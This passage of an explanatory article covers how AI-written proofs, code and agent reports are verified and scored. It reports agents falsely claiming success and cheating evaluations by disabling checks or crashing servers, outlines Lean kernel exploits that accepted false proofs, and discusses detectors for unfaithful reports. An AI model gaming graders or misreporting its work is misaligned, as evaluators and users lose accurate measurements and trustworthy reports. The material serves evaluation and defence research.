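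p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative for x ≥ −1. The written proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong. At x = 0, for example, that product is −1, but p(0) = 1. ChatGPT returned a correct Lean proof based on the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean had therefore confirmed the theorem, while the written proof remained wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper controls a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it needs m + 5, and its proof uses a different infinite series. They do not claim that the paper's lemma is false.

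How much this matters depends on the task. If the question is whether the theorem is true, the Lean proof is enough, provided the formal statement matches the theorem. A mathematician who wants to use the paper's lemma in other work needs a separate check of that lemma. If the task was to write a correct proof in ordinary language, Lean has not tested the answer.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can reliably resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that this problem is harder than the halting problem. Their result concerns the worst case, so many papers may still be easy to translate.

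Some mathematicians want more than confirmation that a proof is correct. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but that his belief is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them himself. His objection is mainly about understanding, and it would remain even if the code matched the paper perfectly.

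### Four tests for AI-written Lean code

The Xena Project's post recommends asking four questions before trusting such code. When it was written, nobody had systematically asked all four about OpenAI's release, though the author knew of no reason to expect failures.

| Question | Usual test | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper? | Read the statement and the definitions it depends on | A weaker or different theorem |
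| Does the code compile? | Build it in an isolated environment | Broken proofs |
| Does it use only the accepted axioms? | Run `#print axioms` | False axioms and missing proofs |
| Does a second kernel accept it? | Export the proof and check it again | Bugs in the first kernel |

Computers can carry out most of the last three tests, though a large project may need a very powerful machine. When Anthropic's model produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the post's author tried to compile it, but his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for the proof, and could compile it only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He worked in an isolated environment because compiling Lean code can run other commands, which might delete files.

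A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended one, and the amount of work varies widely. One of OpenAI's results excludes zeros of the Riemann zeta function from part of the region where they might lie. Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts have checked. According to the Xena Project, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

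The post's most extreme example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He considers the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is plausible, because a wrong definition of one group would probably leave the real group off the list and make the theorem false. But a proof wouldn't reveal a definition that was too broad, since a longer list would still contain every group.

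The website Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* asked the same four questions about 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages. Six kernels accepted every file. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems now listed an additional standard axiom because the library had changed. Reading the site's statements against the files also showed that 13 of them claimed more than the files proved, which running the kernels could not have revealed. This is one small site checking itself, so the rate may not hold elsewhere.

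Setting the statement in advance avoids much of this work. Lean's manual treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious and recommends a tool called `comparator` for them. The tool takes a trusted copy of the statement and checks that the submitted file proves it with only the permitted axioms. In Lean's lean-eval benchmark, people review each problem's formal statement before it is added, and `comparator` then checks the solutions automatically.

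### When the kernel has a bug

The kernel is software too, and in the summer of 2026 people found several ways to make it accept invalid proofs. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean file that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a separate kernel by another programmer.

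de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. When a file defines certain complicated types of object, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. Any parameter that the definition never used disappeared from this auxiliary type, so the kernel didn't check it. An invalid expression hidden there could make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, and every other statement follows from that. Lean normally catches the invalid expression earlier, so an attacker had to send the definition straight to the kernel. The developers prepared a fix within an hour of the report on 28 July.

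Nanoda did check the parameter, but the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed a week before. The file exploited both bugs. `comparator` did not protect against this either, as the Lean (2026) release notes acknowledge.

People drew opposite conclusions about the value of a second kernel. Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura argued that independent checking still works, because the attack needed different bugs in two programs, one of them out of date.

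Events in the following weeks partly supported de Moura. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used AI to look for more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all the bugs in his first batch. Later in August, however, the release notes from Lean (2026) described another bug that let a false proof past nanoda as well. A second kernel therefore catches many errors but not all, and it helps most when its design isn't copied from the first. Lean4lean, a third kernel, had the same bug as the official one because it had copied that part of the design.

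Since October, Lean has come with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof of consistency. According to de Moura (2026) in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a proof of `False` unless set theory is inconsistent. The software that compiles and runs con-leche could still have bugs. To guard against these, the developers translated con-leche into Rust and proved that the two versions match.

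These attacks were deliberate. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being told to. For ordinary AI-written proofs, a mismatch between the formal statement and the problem is probably a much greater risk than a faulty kernel, and checking the proof with additional kernels does not reduce that risk.

### Proofs about software

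Proving a program correct requires a *specification*, a formal statement of what the program must do. Like any postcondition, a specification can be weaker than what the user wants. In an extreme case, the specification for sorting a list requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, and the proof takes one line.

Adding "the output contains the same values as the input" to a sorting specification rules out a program that always returns an empty list, but a program that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 still passes. The specification must also require each value to appear the same number of times. If the proof system doesn't require proof that a program halts, as Hoare's original rules didn't, a program that loops forever passes even this stricter specification.

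A precondition can also make a proof trivial. Suppose somebody proves that a program for the twelve-divisor problem is correct "whenever x is below 61 and a solution exists". The smallest solution is 60, and a solution exists only when x is at least 61. The precondition therefore never holds, so every program satisfies the specification, including one that prints nothing.

These gaps matter more when one model writes the code, the specification and the proof. A weak specification is easier to prove, and the same misreading can appear in all three. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, discuss how an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise a software kit in Lean, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They agree that the bugs were real, but point out that the proofs cover only the model's formal description of the code. If that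 description differs from the code that runs, a valid proof may provide little assurance about the product.

*VeriEquivBench* (2025), a benchmark for formally verified code, addresses weak specifications by testing whether code and specification match in both directions. Let f(x) be the program's output for input x, and let S(x, y) mean that the specification allows output y. For a task with one right output per input, the two directions are:

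- For every x, S(x, f(x)) is true, so the program obeys the specification.
- For every x and y, if S(x, y) is true, then y = f(x), so the specification allows no other output.

An ordinary correctness proof shows that a program's output satisfies the specification, but not that the specification rules out every other output. For example, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies a weak sorting specification that only requires the output to be in order, but that specification also allows 1, 2, 3. The full specification also requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, so it allows only the output that a correct sorting program returns.

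The comparison needs no reference answer, which makes it practical for large numbers of problems. For the same reason, it can't detect an error when the program and the specification misread the problem in the same way. If both require only one prime neighbour, they match perfectly, including on 96. The simple form of the comparison above would also reject a good specification for a task with several correct outputs.

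### Proofs for 123 software libraries

A proof can also be valuable when its specification covers much less than full correctness, as long as no one claims more than the specification covers. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. In some cases it first had to fix bugs it had found, some of which had gone unnoticed for years. Formal verification used to be far too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took experts 20 person-years.

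The project started from existing tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz, which checks open-source libraries by *fuzzing*. Fuzzing means running a small test program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each test program implies the specification that no input should crash it. Fuzzing can only sample the inputs, while Claude's proofs cover every input up to a fixed size.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs apply to 239 of these test programs and to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. They establish that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The number of possible inputs under that limit has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not test them all.

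The specification doesn't require correct output, so a decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy it. The proofs also don't cover functions that the test programs never call, or programs that run several threads at once. And since the proofs concern code compiled for RISC-V, they don't directly apply to the same library on an Intel or Arm processor, which runs different machine code.

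## Independent verification and scoring in evaluations

Most answers come without a proof or certificate, so an evaluation needs a reviewer, which may be a program, another model or a person. A reviewer can depend on the solver in four ways, each of which can lead it to accept a wrong answer. The twelve-divisor problem, whose answer is 72, illustrates all four.

| What the reviewer shares with the solver | How a wrong answer passes |
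|---|---|
| The report | The solver reports 60 and writes that it tested all 99 numbers, and the reviewer believes it |
| The code | The reviewer calls the solver's `prime` function, which accepts 91, and passes 90 |
| The reading of the task | The reviewer works from the solver's summary, which asks for only one prime neighbour, and passes 96 |
| Typical errors | The reviewer starts from the original wording and writes new code, but also takes 91 for a prime |

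An evaluator can prevent the first three by withholding the solver's report, code and summary. The last is harder to prevent, because two reviewers who never communicate can still make the same mistake. For example, both might guess that 91 is prime, as many people would, although it equals 7 × 13.

### When two checks miss the same errors

Recall that the average self-check misses 39% of wrong answers, and that adding a second lowers this to 15% if their errors are independent but not at all if they miss the same answers. In general, if each check misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss a share

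m² + ρm(1 − m)

| Correlation between the misses | Wrong answers that pass both checks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15% |
| 0.21 | 20% |
| 0.56 | 29% |
| 1 | 39% |

Separate work does not guarantee independent errors. The classic evidence comes from *N-version programming*, in which several teams each write a program for the same task and a vote among the programs decides each output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, instructed not to discuss the work with each other, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

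The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If program i fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on an input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

If the programs fail independently, the chance that exactly one fails on an input, P₁, is the sum of P₀ × pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) over all the programs, where P₀ is the chance that none fails and pᵢ is the failure rate of program i. The chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the failure rates in the experiment, this gives about 126 inputs in a million. Two or more programs actually failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many. Eight programs failed at once on two of those inputs.

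About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when the computer rounds. Others forgot one of the two angles, 0° and 180°, at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

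The experiment covered one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming disputed it, and the researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had argued that voting might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it was useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. Five coding agents, running 23 models, wrote the program in three programming languages, and 48 versions passed the 200 tests. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, while about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. In 158 pairs of programs from different agents, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same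 inputs.

The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three given points. Many of the faulty programs used the circle that passes through all three. If the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, the circle whose diameter is the longest side is smaller and also contains all three points.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Most of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, since without it the average for single programs would have been about 173.

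In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of voting over 224 contest-style problems and twelve models. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from the same model, the share was below 30%. Using several models therefore helps, but it doesn't make their errors independent.

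### Panels of model judges

Many evaluations use language models as judges, and some take a vote among several. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), judges had to say which of two responses was better, and the researchers compared their choices with trusted labels. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

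independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, so together they were worth about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were much more accurate, but their correlation was 0.56, so they were worth only about 1.4.

The three leading models were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. Three judges with the same accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 98%. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the trusted labels, because a wrong label counts against every judge that gives the right answer. When judges are wrong only 8% of the time, even a few bad labels could considerably raise the correlation between their errors.

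Researchers disagree about how much it helps to choose judges from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make substantially more similar errors. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between leading models from one company and from several. Both found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. Even a different kind of judge may not help, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model. This could be due to shared training, an overly literal reading of the criteria by both kinds of model, or disagreement among the human raters.

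Adding weaker judges to a panel makes the judges' errors more independent without necessarily making the panel's verdicts more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five open ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three leading models alone. They recommend measuring each judge's accuracy and shared errors on a small set of trusted examples, then choosing a voting method before applying it to new data.

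### Judges that follow confident wording

Advani tested whether judges could distinguish false successes from real ones in tau2-bench, the customer service benchmark, using *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Each judge scores every run on how likely it is to have failed. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting half. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for random guessing. For example, if three false successes get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two real ones get 0.5 and 0.2, the false success scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

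Across all judges and prompts, the highest score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it couldn't see the agent's closing message. With the message, it scored 0.58. This fits the earlier finding that judges trust confident closing messages, but removing the message did not solve the whole problem. Sonnet scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, which the agent had not seen.

Simple trained detectors did better. One type counts single words and word pairs to learn which are typical of false successes. It scored about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. In AppWorld, where the detector was given only the sequence of actions, it scored 0.95. Agents that falsely claimed success there had often looked up information repeatedly without changing anything.

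Advani also reports that when each method flags 10% of runs for human review, the detector finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge 13%. This comparison is misleading because the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the detector's test and about 45% in the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flags only 10% of runs can find no more than 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on this share, so 0.83 against 0.64 is the fairer comparison.

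Half of the runs the detector flagged were false alarms. Its AUROC also fell to about 0.69 when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Adding 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the AUROC to between 0.79 and 0.83. Such a detector learns what false successes tend to look like, so those of an agent with a different style could go undetected.

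### Checking each claim against the records

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra and checks a coding agent's report against the transcript of the work before it. It lists the claims that the transcript could confirm or refute, looks for the relevant records, and judges each claim with a reason and an excerpt. In one case, it caught an agent's false claim that a list had "infinite scroll", when the saved code loaded more entries only if the user pressed a button.

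The researchers compared the method with the same model given the same material and a one-line request to find any unfaithful claims. They tested both on 2,356 claims from 409 real reports. *Precision* is the share of flagged claims that are unfaithful, and *recall* is the share of unfaithful claims that are flagged. *F1* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and *macro-F1* is the average of the F1 for unfaithful claims and the F1 for faithful ones.

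| Method | Precision on unfaithful claims | Recall on unfaithful claims | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 90.93% | 86.98% | 93.06% |
| One-line request | 78.75% | 59.71% | 80.42% |

With the one-line request, the model missed four in ten unfaithful claims. Part of the reason may be that the request did not include an instruction to go through every claim. FaithDetector sometimes required too much evidence. For example, it flagged an agent's report that an installation command had created a file because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards, even though the command normally creates it. The test measured agreement with human annotations, so any mistake the annotators shared with the detector would count as a success.

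A transcript can show that an agent tried to save a file, while the final state shows whether the file is there. SAURON, the verifier in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), examines both. It works in three steps:

1. An investigator model searches the transcript and the final state and proposes factual claims, each with the place where the evidence is.
2. A verifier goes to that place and checks the claim. It compares exact values mechanically and gives claims that need interpretation to a separate model, which sees only the claim and the cited passage.
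3. The investigator proposes a verdict on each requirement, and another component accepts the verdict only if the verified claims support it.

For example, one requirement was that the Amazon spending total in a saved report match the account data. The report listed $1,147, but the transcript showed that the agent had retrieved $1,832.48, so the report did not meet the requirement.

Sanayei and colleagues compared SAURON with four existing verifiers, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The first test used 2,586 requirements from 100 personal assistant tasks, with human verdicts on each. The F1 below is for finding requirements the agent did not meet. The second test used 637 pairs of runs, each with one clean run and one with a planted fault.

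| Verifier | Sees the final state | Sees the transcript | F1 | Planted faults detected | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | yes | yes | 0.96 | 97% | 2% |
| Gandalf | yes | no | 0.92 | 52% | 43% |
| Archipelago | yes | no | 0.92 | 58% | 50% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | yes | yes | 0.52 | 78% | 42% |
| Autorubric | no | no | 0.65 | 51% | 68% |

Autorubric scored no higher than 0.70 with any of eight models when it evaluated only the agent's final response. When given the full transcript, it detected 84% of the planted faults and flagged 13% of the clean runs. Access alone isn't enough, however, because Agent-as-a-Judge had access to everything and had the lowest F1.

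Half of the runs in the second test had faults. If only 7% did, about a fifth of SAURON's alarms would be false at the same error rates. On the first test, SAURON's verdicts differed from the human annotators' on 65 requirements. All but three of these differences were about how to read the requirement, so better evidence would not have settled most of them. SAURON was stricter than the annotators in 48 cases.

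### Why the results differ so much

Advani's judges did little better than chance, while FaithDetector and SAURON agreed closely with people. This may be because Advani's judges included GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are much older than GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra reached a macro-F1 of 80% even with the one-line request.

The second reason is access to records. The evidence for this is stronger because Sanayei and colleagues kept the model fixed. Taking the transcript away from SAURON lowered its F1 by 0.15, while removing the step that checks claims against their sources lowered it by only 0.03. Advani's judges could read the tool outputs in the transcript but could not inspect the final database.

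The tasks also differ. FaithDetector only has to decide whether a statement fits the transcript, and SAURON gets a list of separate requirements. Advani's judges had to give one verdict on a whole customer service conversation, which fails if a single detail in the database is wrong. AUROC and F1 measure different things, so the gap between 0.64 and 0.96 can't be interpreted directly. Rerunning Advani's test with a current model would show how much of the gap comes from the original model's age. Until then, the safest conclusion is that a judge should have the records and be required to cite them.

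### An evaluation protocol

Evaluators have no settled standard for this work. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (early 2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, the US standards agency, described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. The following five steps cover the main risks.

1. Fix the success condition before the run.
2. Keep the grader out of the solver's reach.
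3. Record the solver's claim separately from the result.
4. Try the grader on answers already known to be right or wrong.
5. Read the transcripts.

Fixing the condition in advance prevents the evaluator from adjusting it to fit a plausible answer. In a small experiment with browser agents, the experimenter decided beforehand what the final page had to show and did not show the agents this test. Many of the 160 runs failed, but no agent admitted it, and only the page check revealed the failures. The condition should describe the state at the end of the run, because an agent can log in correctly, click "Logout" and then report a successful login. The instructions should state every requirement and leave out only the details of the test.

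The second step matters because agents can exploit the grader. Hamin and Edelman report that CAISI searched its old evaluation transcripts for *evaluation cheating*, which means solving a task in a way that makes the measurement invalid. Some agents had found the answer online or in a newer version of the code. Others had satisfied the grader without doing the task, for example by disabling a check in the program, or by flooding a server with data until it crashed instead of exploiting the security flaw specified in the task. Between 0.1% and 4.8% of the transcripts contained successful cheating, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating. These are lower limits, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts were much more common.

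An agent can cheat without breaking a stated rule. According to CAISI's *Background*, what matters for a measurement is whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI recommends restoring test files before grading, adding tests that the agent can't see, removing files that reveal the solution and limiting internet access. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline. It also recommends stating the rules clearly and enforcing them, since otherwise a model that ignores a rule can outscore one that follows it.

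For the third step, the evaluator can ask the agent for a fixed entry such as "done", "not done" or "unsure". The grader should give its verdict without seeing this entry.

Trying the grader on known answers gives its error rates, and these can correct the final score. Suppose the grader passes a share c of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. If a share s of all answers is right, the share that passes is q = cs + f(1 − s), so

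s = (q − f) / (c − f)

For example, if the grader passes 95% of right answers, 10% of wrong ones and 61% of the answers in the evaluation, then the share of those answers that are right is s = (0.61 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 60%. The known answers used to measure the grader's error rates should resemble the ones it will grade, and there should be enough of them to estimate those rates precisely. A grader that rejects all of 30 known wrong answers could still have a false-pass rate of nearly 10%.

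Reading transcripts reveals problems that the verdict doesn't show, such as a copied solution or a faulty test. This is slow for long runs, so CAISI uses several models to find suspicious passages and people to confirm them. The models did better when they had the intended solution and examples of what to flag and what to ignore. CAISI started with reviewer models that flagged too much, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but will never see a case that no model flagged. Disagreements between the models also helped identify unclear rules.

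### Counting claims and outcomes together

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It claims success on those 60 and on 30 of the 40 it gets wrong.

| | Claimed success | Made no claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Wrong | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The same 30 false claims are 30% of all answers, 75% of the wrong answers and 33% of all claims. A published evaluation should give the number of answers, wrong answers, claims and false claims, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

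Accuracy alone doesn't show whether an agent admits failure. Suppose a second agent gets 55 of 100 questions right and claims success on all 55, as well as on 5 of the 45 it gets wrong. It is less accurate than the first agent, but only 5 of its 60 claims (8%) are false, so for many users it would be the better choice.

### A score that makes false claims costly

A scoring rule can take this into account by giving 1 point for a right answer that the agent claims, 0 for making no claim, and −k for a wrong answer that it claims. If the agent's answer is right with probability p, a claim earns on average

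p − k(1 − p)

This is more than 0, the score for making no claim, only if p is greater than k / (1 + k).

| Penalty k | A claim pays only if the chance of being right is above | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 55 |
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 50 |
| 2 | 67% | 0 | 45 |
| 3 | 75% | −30 | 40 |
| 9 | 90% | −210 | 10 |

With no penalty, an agent always raises its expected score by claiming success, however unlikely its answer is to be right. The second agent scores higher than the first when k exceeds 0.2. At k = 2 the first agent scores 0, the same as if it had never claimed anything.

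The penalty k should reflect how much harm a false claim does. If users need at least a 90% chance that an answer is right before they can rely on the agent's claim, then k = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The agent should know k in advance, because otherwise it can't choose a sensible threshold for making a claim. It also needs a good estimate of its own chance of being right, and an overconfident agent will keep losing points.

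Grader errors shift the threshold. With k = 3, a claim should have a positive expected score only if its probability p of being right is above 75%. But if the grader passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the claim earns a point with probability 0.95p + 0.30(1 − p), which exceeds 75% once p is above 69%. A lenient grader therefore rewards some claims that the rule was meant to discourage, and training on these scores could teach a model to make them.

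The rule also treats each answer as a whole, but a long report may be accurate on nine points and wrong on one. Yang and colleagues propose scoring the report separately from the task and checking each claim against the records. To test such a score, they suggest comparing three reports of the same work: one that is accurate, one that overstates the work and one that is too cautious. All three should get the same credit for the task, and the accurate report should get the highest score for reporting. A score that only penalised false claims would favour the agent that reported as little as possible.
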